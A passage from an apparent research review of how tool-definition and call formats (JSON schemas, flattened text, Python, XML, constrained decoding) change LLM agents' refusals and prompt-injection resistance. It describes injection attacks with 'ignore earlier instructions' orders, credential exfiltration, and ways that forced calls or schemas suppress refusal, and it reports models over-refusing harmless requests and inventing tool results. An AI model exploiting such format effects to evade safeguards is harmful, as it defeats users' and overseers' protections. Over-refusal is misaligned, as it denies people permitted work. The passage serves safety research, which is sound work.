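Prompt length explains little of the drop in Llama or Mistral. Padding the chat prompt with harmless role descriptions lowered their scores by 0.011 and 0.017. It lowered Qwen's score by 0.034, more than half of the 0.059 that flattening recovered. Flattened definitions are shorter than schemas, so some of Qwen's recovery may come from the shorter prompt.

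### A weaker signal or a different one?

All the scores in the table use a direction derived from chat prompts. Pan and colleagues kept it fixed to compare every prompt on the same scale. With a fixed direction, however, a lower score could mean either that the model no longer represents harm or that it represents harm differently when it has tools. When the researchers derived a new direction from agent prompts, Llama's score rose from 0.740 to 0.834, so about half of the fall from 0.927 came from using a chat direction outside chat.

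Rodríguez and colleagues used AgentHarm requests and found a similar gap in the same model, the one Pan and colleagues studied most closely. The chat direction scored 0.809 on prompts with tools, while a direction derived from those prompts scored 0.892. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.22, tied for the lowest among their eight models, whereas two estimates from the same kind of prompt had a similarity of 0.99. The chat direction therefore poorly captures how this model represents harm when it has tools.

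Flattening may therefore help only because flattened definitions look more like ordinary chat text than JSON does, so a direction derived from chat prompts fits them better. The model could still recognise harm equally well in both formats. Deriving a new direction from prompts with flattened definitions would test this. If its score were also about 0.834, flattening would have made the signal easier to find with a chat direction without making it clearer. Pan and colleagues don't report that score.

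AUROC also can't detect the raised refusal threshold that Rodríguez and colleagues found when models had tools. It depends only on how requests rank against each other, so a model could raise its threshold until it refused nothing without changing its AUROC. A fall in AUROC to 0.740 or 0.834 seems too small to explain a drop in refusal rate from 58% to 3%, since the model still usually ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

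Both accounts could be right, with schemas blurring the signal and also raising the threshold. One could check this by plotting refusals against signal strength separately for each format. Rodríguez and colleagues made such plots but used only one format for the definitions. Pan and colleagues compared formats but didn't plot refusals this way.

The name "refusal direction" adds to the difficulty, because Pan and colleagues derive theirs by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with accepted ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that models represent the two separately. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along a refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. A lower score on Pan and colleagues'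 direction could therefore mean that the model represents the request as less harmful, that its representation of refusal is weaker, or both.

### The Schema Direction

Pan and colleagues next measured what changes in the activations when the same definition appears as a schema instead of flattened text. They call the average change the Schema Direction. At each layer, for a category $c$ of requests (harmful or harmless), it is

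$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_c}\left[h_{\text{schema}}(x) - h_{\text{flat}}(x)\right]$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of requests in category $c$, and $h_{\text{schema}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{flat}}(x)$ are the activations for request $x$ at the last token before the reply, when the tools are defined in a JSON schema and in a plain description, respectively.

In Llama, the schemas moved harmful requests away from refusal at every layer, since the Schema Direction for these requests always had a negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction. For harmless requests, the similarity was negative in the early layers but positive in the later ones, so the schemas moved harmful and harmless requests toward each other in the later layers.

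This isn't separate evidence from the AUROC results. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, then $(R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot \hat r$ is exactly the change in the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, so a smaller gap has to appear in at least one of the two Schema Directions. The directions also show that the gap shrinks partly because harmful requests score lower, not just because harmless ones score higher.

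It is also unclear whether the schemas affect refusal in particular. Pan and colleagues established that harmful requests move away from refusal when definitions become schemas, but not that they move further in that direction than in many others. They used random directions as a baseline, but compared plain cosine similarities without adjusting for how much activations normally vary along each direction. Rodríguez and colleagues made that adjustment when they compared the harm shift from chat to tools with shifts along random directions, and Llama-3.1-8B's harm shift ranked at only the 26th percentile.

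The effect was still visible at the first token Llama generated. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separated along the refusal direction with flattened definitions, but were much closer together with schemas. However, that token may already begin a tool call or a refusal, in which case its activations partly reflect a decision the model has made.

Intervening on the activations is a stronger test. Pan and colleagues left the schemas in the prompt and subtracted the Schema Direction for harmful requests, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, from the activations at one layer:

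$$h' = h - \alpha\,\hat R_{\text{harmful}}$$

They chose the layer where the refusal direction best separated harmful from harmless requests, and repeated the subtraction at every step of generation. Llama's responses to harmful requests were:

| Response | Strength 0 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5.0% | 47.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Valid harmful call | 95.0% | 45.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
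| Unusable output | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100.0% |

The important result is at strength 4, where refusals rose by 42.5 points and few outputs broke down. At strength 8, harmful calls almost disappeared, but mostly because the model no longer produced usable output. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that adding vectors to a model's activations tends to disrupt them and harm fluency.

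The test shows that changing Llama's activations along this direction can restore many refusals, but it is less certain that the change works by undoing the effect of the schemas. Pan and colleagues don't report the length of the average shift from flattened text to schema, so a strength of 4 could remove only part of that shift or go well beyond it. They also don't report subtracting a random direction of the same length, which might have stopped some of the calls too.

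The lack of a comparison with harmless requests matters more. Reading a schema presumably prepares a model to write a call as well as affecting how it interprets the request. Subtracting the direction could then make Llama less likely to use tools even for harmless requests, much as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. The test may also have been small, since every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a sample of 40 requests.

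Some independent evidence supports a link between JSON and refusal inside the model. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-2-7B in ordinary chat without tools. They found that adding a vector that only encourages JSON output increased the share of harmful requests the model carried out from 0% to 11.5%.

### SafeKeep and SafeJudge

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of format inside SafeKeep, a safeguard that adds a safety check before the agent acts. They don't report the simplest test of behaviour, which would be to give an agent flattened definitions and count its refusals.

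In this check, the model reads the request, the agent's role and instructions, and flattened definitions of the tools. It answers YES if the request would be unsafe to carry out and NO otherwise. If the answer is NO, the agent proceeds with its usual schema-formatted definitions. If the answer is YES, SafeKeep blocks the tools and begins the reply with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which the model then continues. The same model judges the request and acts as the agent, without any retraining.

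SafeJudge is the control. It has the same two stages, but the model reads schema-formatted definitions during the safety check. The two safeguards differ only in the format of the definitions at that point. On AgentHarm's 176 harmful and 176 harmless requests, the results were:

| Model | Harmful refused: no safeguard | Harmful refused: SafeJudge | Harmful refused: SafeKeep | Harmless handled: no safeguard | Harmless handled: SafeJudge | Harmless handled: SafeKeep |
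|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% | 98.3% | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 100% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 94.4% | 56.8% | 87.0% |

The figures for harmless requests don't appear in the paper, but they follow from its accuracy scores. Accuracy is the share of all requests that the agent handled correctly, which for a harmful request means refusing it. Since there are as many harmful requests as harmless ones, accuracy is the average of the two rates, and so

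$$\text{harmless handled} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{refusal rate}$$

With SafeJudge, GPT-5.4-mini had an accuracy of 61.6% and a refusal rate of 66.4%, which gives 2 × 61.6 − 66.4 = 56.8%. Rounding in the published scores can shift these results slightly. For example, the formula gives 100.1% for Gemini without a safeguard.

Averaged over the four models, refusals of harmful requests were 45.0% with SafeJudge and 70.6% with SafeKeep. The two 8B models account for all of this gain. Gemini gained 9.0 points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 9.0, so the format of the definitions made no difference to their average. Adding either safety check raised that average from 39.45% to 68.45%. Either nine-point change could be partly chance, because there were only 176 requests and many were variants of one another.

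GPT-5.4-mini refused more harmful requests when it read schemas, but it also flagged more harmless ones, so its higher refusal rate is not a sign of better judgement or evidence against flattening. It mishandled 5.6% of harmless requests without a safeguard, 43.2% with SafeJudge and 13.0% with SafeKeep. Some of these failures may not be refusals, but SafeJudge and SafeKeep differ only in the format of the safety check, so over-refusal is almost certainly the main cause.

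One simple measure of judgement is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones mishandled. An agent that refuses at random scores about zero. Switching from SafeJudge to SafeKeep raised this score from 6.2 to 58.6 for Llama, from 34.0 to 67.6 for Qwen, from 56.8 to 66.4 for Gemini and from 23.2 to 44.4 for GPT-5.4-mini.

This improvement in all four models is the paper's best evidence that format matters for safety. Schemas seem to make the safety check less accurate, and the direction of the errors depends on the model. With schemas, Llama let almost everything through, while GPT-5.4-mini blocked too much. This describes the results better than Pan and colleagues' explanation that schemas simply suppress refusal, which predicts that every model would refuse less.

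Llama's 66-point gap may partly reflect failures to answer the question. An 8B model given JSON tool definitions may write a tool call when asked for a YES or a NO, and Pan and colleagues don't report how they counted such answers. If anything other than YES let a request through, Llama would appear to rate almost every request safe, as it did with SafeJudge.

Refusal rates alone can also make a safeguard that leaves the schemas in place look more effective than it is. Adding AgentHarm's safety prompt, which lists types of harmful request and tells the agent to refuse them, raised Llama's refusals from 5.0% to 30.1%. But by the same calculation as above, the agent with this prompt mishandled 28.7% of the harmless requests, so it barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

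Flattening had a more consistent effect on prompt injection. On InjecAgent, the average attack success rate across the four models was:

| Attack | No safeguard | SafeJudge | SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction alone | 26.5% | 19.1% | 2.3% |
| Planted instruction after an order to ignore earlier ones | 24.7% | 22.2% | 2.7% |

Here the benefit extended beyond the small models. For the planted instruction alone, the success rate against Gemini was 32.8% with SafeJudge and 0.4% with SafeKeep. GPT-5.4-mini resisted every attack even without a safeguard, so its results provide no evidence about the effect of format.

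These rates are shares of valid outputs, which Llama produced much more often with SafeKeep. The larger problem is that every case in this test contains an attack, so a model that answered YES to everything would get the best possible score, 0%. Its refusals would presumably count as valid outputs. A YES also stops the innocent task that the user asked for. Without harmless tool results for comparison, we can't tell from the injection figures whether SafeKeep recognises attacks or tends to flag tool results whether or not they contain one.

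### What flattening changes besides the punctuation

The plain description omits the argument types and the markers for required arguments as well as the JSON syntax. These details don't indicate whether a request is harmful, but a list of typed and required fields resembles a form, and it may prompt a model to start filling it in. In that case, the extra information would matter rather than the notation. Testing a plain-text definition that included the types and marked the required arguments would separate the effect of the information from that of the notation.

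The flattened version may sometimes also add information. In Pan and colleagues' example of a weather tool, the flattened definition explains what each argument means, while the JSON version gives only its type. However, the example may be abridged, and the researchers say the conversion preserves the arguments' meaning.

The experiments also don't show that natural language is safer than code, because they compare JSON with a mixture of code-like notation and short notes. A flattened definition begins with a line such as `get_weather(city, unit)`, which is almost a Python function signature. If looking like code were enough to weaken refusal, flattening should have helped less than it did.

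Where the definitions appear in the prompt, and the wording around them, could also matter. Pan and colleagues built their agent prompts with each model's native chat template, which normally inserts tools at a fixed place with fixed wording around them. If the flattened definitions were added as ordinary prompt text instead, the comparison also includes a switch away from the template's built-in way of presenting tools.

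The effect of a schema may also depend on the rest of the prompt. The researchers always added the definitions after the role description and the tool-use instructions. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate with visible tools ranged from 55.1% to 9.6%, depending on how strongly the prompt urged it to call them. Xie and colleagues found that the same model refused about 75% of directly harmful requests that needed a single tool call, and almost none in a multi-step setting. Llama's refusal rate is therefore not always 3% when it reads tool definitions.

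The models' familiarity with the tools may also influence the results. The tools in the 400 pairs come from three public datasets that developers use to train models in function calling. Some of the tested models may have learned to call these tools from the same schemas, so the effect might be weaker with new tools.

Most of the evidence about how the effect arises also comes from one model. Pan and colleagues measured the Schema Direction, the first generated token and the effect of steering only in Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest drop in AUROC and the largest gain from SafeKeep. The paper doesn't test schemas in XML or any other structured notation. Testing an XML version with the same nesting, types and required fields would show whether JSON itself is the problem or any formal schema has the same effect.

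## Do JSON, XML and code-style calls differ from one another in safety?

Researchers do not appear to have tested this directly. A search of preprints found no study that gives an agent the same harmful or injected tasks and changes only the syntax of its calls. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, also found no recent agent-safety benchmark that "varies how the same action is written". The nearest evidence is a 2024 experiment in which one version of GPT-4 followed planted instructions 3.6 to 6.6 times as often with prompted calls as with native ones, but the two set-ups differed in more than syntax. Other experiments show that the interface changes what agents do on harmless tasks, but they did not measure safety. Pan and colleagues found that models judge requests better with flattened tool definitions, but they did not change the format of the calls.

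One obstacle to comparing these formats is that providers' native interfaces convert tool definitions internally and return calls only as JSON (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026, *Notation Matters*). Testing another format therefore requires prompted calling, where the formats also differ in how familiar they are to the model. If an agent behaved less safely with XML calls than with JSON calls, the cause could be XML itself or the model's lack of practice with that particular kind of XML.

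### Native and prompted calls from the same model

Zhan and colleagues ran gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from mid-2023, on InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks in two ways. For prompted calling they used ReAct, a pattern in which the model writes a "Thought", then an "Action" that names the tool and an "Action Input" with the arguments. For native calling they used OpenAI's function-calling interface. As a share of valid outputs, the attack success rates were:

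| Attack | Prompted (ReAct) | Native |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction alone: direct harm | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Planted instruction alone: data theft | 31.9% | 10.1% |
| Planted instruction alone: all cases | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| With an order to ignore earlier instructions: direct harm | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| With an order to ignore earlier instructions: data theft | 59.9% | 10.1% |
| With an order to ignore earlier instructions: all cases | 47.0% | 7.1% |

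Malformed calls can't explain the gap, because at least 98.8% of outputs were valid in every condition. The two versions differed mainly in whether the agent started to follow the attacker. To steal data in this test, the agent has to fetch the user's private data and then send it away. With the planted instruction alone, the prompted agent took the first step in 32.7% of valid cases and the native agent in 10.1%. Once they had fetched the data, both almost always sent it away (97.7% of the time for the prompted agent and 100% for the native one).

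The gap is also too large to be chance, but syntax is only one possible cause. ReAct calls usually carry their arguments as JSON too, so this hardly compares JSON with another notation. ReAct also asks for reasoning before each call, which the native version did not. It keeps the tool's result, including the attacker's text, in one running record with the agent's own earlier steps, whereas OpenAI's interface passes results in separate messages. A model that has learned to treat those messages as data might ignore instructions in them regardless of how it writes calls.

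The wording of the prompt also matters. The ReAct prompt told the agents not to use tools in ways that could harm the user, which should have made the prompted agents safer. But when Zhan and colleagues gave those agents a shorter ReAct prompt with the same call format, direct-harm attacks succeeded less often. GPT-3.5 had a similar gap between prompted and native calling (23.7% against 3.8%), but the two figures come from different versions of the model.

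The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, for this model, the full native-calling setup resisted injection much better than the full ReAct setup. It is unclear whether this holds for current models. GPT-5.4-mini resisted every InjecAgent attack in Pan and colleagues' tests, so the call format may now make little difference on attacks this simple.

Prompted calling can also make an agent less capable, which would push a safety score the other way. In *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.3 with native calls and 35.6 with prompted calls when it had a small set of tools, and 62.4 and 15.1 in a more complex setting. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between the call template in the prompt and the one Claude was trained on. Claude's hallucination rate exceeded 70%, and it often invented the tool's response although the prompt told it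 not to. But Qwen3-30B-A3B scored slightly higher with prompted calls in both settings. An agent that invents the result of a harmful call without making the call does no harm, so switching to prompted calls could make some models look safer than they are.

### Models don't always use the format they are given

Anyone comparing call formats also has to decide how to treat calls written in the wrong format. This problem arose in *A Brief Exploration of Data Exfiltration using GCG Suffixes* (Valbuena, 2024), a white paper from Microsoft's AI Red Team that tested attacks using planted instructions. Three models had a simulated tool for sending data over a network, which the system prompt described as a Python function. The system prompt also contained a dummy credential and an instruction not to share it. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote a valid Python call to send the credential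 over the network.

Valbuena compared two versions of the planted instruction. The prompt mentioned only Python, but Phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5 often wrote the call in JSON instead. When only Python calls counted, one version made GPT-3.5 20% more likely to leak the credential. When JSON calls counted too, the two versions were equally successful. That version therefore made the model more likely to write the call in Python, but no more likely to try to leak the credential. GPT-4o never complied with either version.

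The same mistake would bias the main result of an experiment comparing syntaxes. Suppose an agent complies with half of all harmful requests in both conditions, but writes a third of its calls in JSON when told to use Python. A harness that reads only the requested format would record about 33% compliance in the Python condition and 50% in the JSON condition. Python would seem safer even though the agent complied equally often in both. Researchers can avoid this by counting attempted calls written in any recognisable notation and separately recording which ones the harness would have run.

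Some agents also switch interfaces. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares MCP tools with command-line tools on a software task. Only six of the 21 runs it examined used the attached MCP tools exclusively, so grouping runs by assigned interface would mix the two kinds of tool use.

Existing benchmarks may mix call formats too. One prompt published with AgentHarm tells the model to write each call between function tags and forbids "the standard JSON function calling format". If Andriushchenko and colleagues used this prompt for some models and native calls for others, part of the difference between those models' scores could come from the format. Such a comparison couldn't isolate the effect of syntax, because the model would change along with the format.

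### Can a notation hide the harm?

A model might recognise a dangerous action more easily in one notation than in another. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *RedCode*, using the agents of the time. They wrote 750 risky Python snippets covering 25 scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive system file, and translated 20 of the scenarios into Bash, the language of the Linux command line. They also described each snippet in words, first as a short summary and then as a longer description of the steps. The agents ran in sealed environments, where a script checked whether the harm had occurred.

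Guo and colleagues found that agents refused less often when a request described a risky operation in words than when it contained the code, and less often for Bash than for Python. They think a description needs more interpretation before the danger becomes clear. They suggest that the models were more careful with Python because they were more proficient in it. However, the study varied the format of the user's request, not the agent's call. An agent that received a description still had to write the risky code before running it, so it acted through code in both cases.

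A second part of the benchmark suggests the opposite. It contains 160 requests for malicious software, each written as the opening of a Python function with a comment describing what the function should do. GPT-4 refused only 13.8% and GPT-4o 19.4%, although Guo and colleagues report that most such models reject requests for malware in plain language. They suspect that safety training covers requests in code less well, and also mention the amount of detail in each request as a possible reason. Claude Opus still refused 98.9%. This part has no plain-language versions of its requests, so it is weaker evidence than the first. Together, the two parts do not support a general rule that models are more careful, or less careful, with code.

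In *RedCode*, Guo and colleagues also found that ReAct agents generally refused more risky requests than agents built on CodeAct, the framework in which Wang and colleagues had models act by writing Python. CodeLlama-7B's refusal and attack success rates also differed between frameworks. But ReAct's higher refusal rate could easily have nothing to do with Python. Guo and colleagues think the likely reason is that ReAct asks the model to think before it acts. Two of the four CodeAct models also had extra training for agent tasks, and they refused least of all. The ReAct group included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which had no counterpart under CodeAct.

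Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran the best-controlled test of notation, but they tested guards, which are models that read an agent's proposed call and decide whether to allow it. They took proposed actions from AgentDojo and AgentHarm and used a program to rewrite each one as a Python call and as a shell command. The program then parsed each new version to check that the tool and arguments were unchanged. The user's request, the history and the correct verdict also stayed the same. To measure how much verdicts change for trivial reasons, they also tested versions with only an extra space at the end or an extra tool in the list.

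The notation had little effect on large general-purpose models, and no frontier model's error rate changed by more than 3.4 percentage points. Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more harmless actions when the actions were written as shell commands, with increases of 21 to 47 points on the AgentDojo actions. Python caused smaller shifts. The fifth specialised guard was stable, so specialised training doesn't always make a guard sensitive to notation. Converting the rewritten calls back to JSON before passing them to the guard removed the problem.

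Demirkiran and Ernstberger's result makes it less likely that a strong model would miss a harmful action just because it is written as Python or a shell command. The result is more worrying for small models. But a guard judges a call that is already written, while an agent has to decide whether to make the call, often before it has produced any of the syntax. An agent could detect harm equally well in every notation and still act more readily in the one it was trained on most.

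### The same actions through two interfaces

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) is the most careful study of how an interface affects an agent's choices. Its method, MICA, gives an agent the same set of actions either as MCP-style tools with structured arguments or as typed commands. The commands offer only the actions available in the MCP version, not a real shell. After decoding, both versions pass through the same checks and execution code, so an agent can't do better with commands simply because it can do more.

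Six models worked in three simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school-level science experiments (ScienceWorld). Their scores with commands and with MCP-style tools were:

| Model | ALFWorld: commands / MCP | WebShop: commands / MCP | ScienceWorld: commands / MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
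| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 on ALFWorld with commands and 20.1 with MCP, but such a large gap was unusual. In the other 17 comparisons, the two interfaces were at most 10.5 points apart. Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight, so neither interface is better in general.

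The scores also don't show how differently the agents behaved. Shi and colleagues compared 2,004 pairs of episodes with the same starting point and looked for the first step at which the two runs differed in the action chosen, the way it failed, its outcome or the recovery from an error. They found one in 1,889 pairs (94.3%), usually near the beginning. Differences in punctuation didn't count if both calls decoded to the same action and had the same effect. This figure needs some caution because a single different step is enough for a pair to count, and two runs with the same interface can also diverge unless the model's output is completely deterministic.

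Most of the divergent pairs differed in which action the model chose, and a smaller number in whether it wrote the action correctly. On WebShop, for example, MCP shifted about 6% of Qwen3-14B's decoded actions from searching to clicking. This matters for safety because it shows that the interface can change which valid action a model takes, as well as cause syntax errors. However, choosing whether to search or click is very different from choosing whether to commit fraud, and Shi and colleagues' tests included no harmful tasks, planted instructions or refusals.

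The two interfaces differed in how they described the available actions, how the model had to write its actions, and how they reported what happened. These parts correspond roughly to tool definitions, calls and results. To separate their effects, the researchers stopped agents at the same point in a task and tested all eight combinations of the parts. Changing how the model had to write its action often had the largest effect on whether it could write one at all. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, it changed the failure rate at this stage by 84.4 percentage points. The effect of each part also depended strongly on the others. A call format that works well with one style of definition may work badly with another, so testing JSON and XML calls only with JSON definitions could be misleading about both.

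An agent can also recover from a failed call. On WebShop, Qwen3-4B's next try after a rejected call was acceptable 77% of the time with MCP and 50% with commands. In a harmful task, a format that makes errors easier to repair would give the agent more successful second attempts, even if it didn't change the agent's willingness to help.

Shi and colleagues used these findings to build a method that separates choosing an action from writing it. The model first commits to an action in a neutral form, then writes it in the required notation. If the written call fails, the model rewrites the same action instead of choosing a new one. Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points across all six combinations of environment and interface. Safety researchers could record the action chosen in the first step to distinguish an agent that declined from one that tried and got the syntax wrong. The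 extra step might change the decision, though, because it gives the model another chance to reason.

### What accuracy comparisons add

Several studies compare formats only on accuracy. They can't show which format is safer, but they indicate how much changing the format can disrupt a model, and so how much it could distort a safety score.

On a test of 309 function-calling tasks, Patel and colleagues found that two of the newest models they studied, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, were 10.6 points more accurate with Python calls than with JSON. Among the five Anthropic models, Python's advantage ranged from 0 to 6.5 points. Most scores are uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the smaller differences may be noise. The large losses with Python came from the three older OpenAI models that mishandled line breaks, so the better format for OpenAI's models depended on their generation.

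Kutschka and Geiger replaced JSON with TOON and TRON, two notations that use fewer tokens. They tested four open-weight models, one of them with and without extended reasoning, on four benchmarks. In one experiment they changed only the tool definitions and results, and in another they changed the calls as well. Average accuracy fell by up to 9 points with TOON and up to 14 with TRON, though one model gained 3 points with TRON. The worst single result was for Mistral-Small-24B, which dropped from 89% to 53% on one group of function-calling tasks when it read TOON but still wrote its calls in JSON. When models also had to write TOON, most could no longer make several calls at once, and a call that failed to parse often led to more rounds of reasoning and more errors.

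XML does much better than JSON in one unusual setting. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Each model tried to fix 100 software bugs three times in each format, with its reasoning, actions and results all in that format. The average success rates were:

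| Base model | JSON | Markdown | XML | Markdown with XML tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% | 33.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 14.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

The differences are far larger than those among trained assistants in most of the other studies. Some of the differences may arise because long reasoning is awkward to write inside JSON, whereas in ordinary native calling only the call itself is JSON. Base models also haven't had refusal training, so testing their refusals would reveal little about a finished product.

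If an agent fixes six times as many bugs with XML calls as with JSON calls, it will probably complete more harmful tasks with XML too. A benchmark that scores completed harm could easily rate JSON as safer only because the agent is less capable overall with JSON. AgentHarm's harmless versions of its tasks would reveal this error, because the agent would complete fewer of those with JSON as well.

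### Code can do more than a single call

Even a careful comparison of JSON with code may measure the effect of how much an agent can do in one action instead of the effect of syntax. Wang and colleagues' instructions, for example, allowed loops, conditions and several tools in one Python action, but only one tool at a time in JSON or plain text.

An agent that makes one JSON call per turn reads each result before it continues, so it has repeated chances to notice that something is wrong. A script can contain the whole sequence of calls, which leaves the agent no chance to reconsider partway through. In Patel and colleagues' set-up, where each call depended on the previous one, the models wrote the entire chain at once and worked out the intermediate values themselves instead of waiting for the tools to return them. On chains of 12 or more calls, Python was 18.8 points more accurate than JSON.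 If the same holds for harmful tasks, using Python would help long attacks in particular.

The call format also affects how many actions an agent completes. When a task required many independent calls, Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave some out at around 70 in JSON but still made all 100 in Python. An agent sending fraudulent messages could therefore reach more people from one decision by writing Python. Loops also make harmful actions harder to count, because one that sends 100 messages could count as one harmful action or 100. A rate per call would make the scripted agent look safer than a rate per message would.

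Code-style calls can also help prevent harm. A harness can check a whole script before running any of it, which can reveal where the sequence of steps leads, whereas a guard that checks one JSON call at a time may find only innocuous steps. Scripts also break easily, and the line-break errors that made the older OpenAI models fail ordinary tasks would have made them fail harmful ones too.

An agent with a shell can do even more damage, because it can do whatever the user's account can do. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must look up European customers in a company database. Through the command line, the agent logs in as an administrator, so it could delete the records as well as read them. The structured tool in the example allows only reading, limits the number of requests and hides the password from the agent. The paper concludes that any command-line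 approach would expose credentials and allow unrestricted changes to the database. That goes too far, since an administrator could give the command-line agent a read-only account, or build a structured tool with full access. The protection in the example comes from the permissions behind the tool, not from JSON.

Comparisons of complete products combine even more of these factors. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) reports different patterns of vulnerability in systems that use function calling and those that use MCP, but attributes them to centralised and distributed designs. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five coding-agent harnesses on 212 risky tasks. Agents of similar competence differed markedly in safety, and the effect of the harness varied with the model and the type of risk. A harness determines the instructions, permissions, available tools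 and safety checks as well as the call format, so these results are good evidence that harnesses affect safety but almost no evidence about the effect of the call format itself.

An experiment would need three conditions to separate the two influences. In the first, the agent writes one JSON call per turn. In the second, it writes one Python call per turn with the values written out, the form Demirkiran and Ernstberger used for their guards. In the third, it may write whole Python programs. A difference between the first two would come from the notation or the model's familiarity with it, and a difference between the last two would come from what programs allow the agent to do. Most published comparisons of code with JSON compare the first condition with the third.

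## What happens when the format leaves no room to refuse?

A model that writes its calls in JSON or XML can usually still write "I can't help with that" instead. Some interfaces remove this option by fixing the form of the answer in advance. A forced call requires the model to use a tool. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a grammar, the set of rules for valid output. Developers can use either or both.

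*The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists the tool-calling settings that providers offered at the time. With OpenAI's models, a developer could let the model decide whether to call a tool, require it to call some tool, require it to call a specific tool, or switch tools off. Anthropic and Google had similar settings. Forcing a call has ordinary uses, such as in a program that sorts incoming email and needs a category for every message, not a chatty reply.

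### How constrained decoding blocks a refusal

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. With constrained decoding, the software works out which tokens could come next in a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest. If $P(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, and $V_G$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows at this point, the new probability is

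$$P_G(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in V_G} P(u)} \quad \text{if } v \in V_G, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Take a thermostat tool with this schema, in which `enum` lists the only values that a field accepts:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "mode": {"enum": ["heat", "cool"]},
    "degrees": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["mode", "degrees"],
  "additionalProperties": false
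}
```

Suppose the model would begin its response with "I", as in "I can't", 97% of the time and with a brace 2% of the time. A JSON object must begin with a brace, so the software blocks every other token. The model must then choose "heat" or "cool" and give a temperature. No field accepts a sentence, so the closest it can come to refusing is to pick a harmless temperature. The output doesn't show that the model would almost always have refused.

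A schema with a free-text field, such as `note`, would be less restrictive because the model could write its refusal there and the output would still be valid. But the harness would still change the temperature unless it checked the note.

### The first token

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* examines how Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning switched off, chooses whether to start a tool call or a text reply. The researchers wrote pairs of harmless coding requests that differed in a single verb. When asked to "write" a function, the model started a tool call, and when asked to "discuss" the same function, it started a text reply. They kept only the pairs in which changing the verb had this effect, so the result shows that a one-word change can switch the model's choice, but not how often it does.

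They also removed parts of the prompt to see what made the model inclined to call tools. The average probability that the first token opened a call was:

| Prompt contents | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool schemas and call template | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Role and tool schemas | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Role and call template | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Call template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

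The call template, which explains how to write a call, produced the tendency even with no tools defined. Adding the tool schemas made the model more responsive to what the user wanted, though part of this effect came from the longer prompt. Pan and colleagues found that schemas made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart in a model's activations. Here, schemas sharpened a different distinction, between requests that need a tool and requests that don't.

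Requests for analysis mostly worked by suppressing the model's existing tendency to call a tool. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between "write" requests and analysis requests. In a separate test set, adding this difference at one layer made the model open a call on every analysis request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the matching "write" requests. The same intervention was weaker in long customer-service conversations, where it stopped 36.7% of calls and started a call on 70% of turns that would have been text. The general pattern recurred in seven models.

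The study included no harmful requests, so it doesn't show that refusals work the same way. If refusals do depend on suppressing a tendency to call tools, a forced call would bypass them, because the model could no longer choose not to make a call.

### What forcing does to harmful requests

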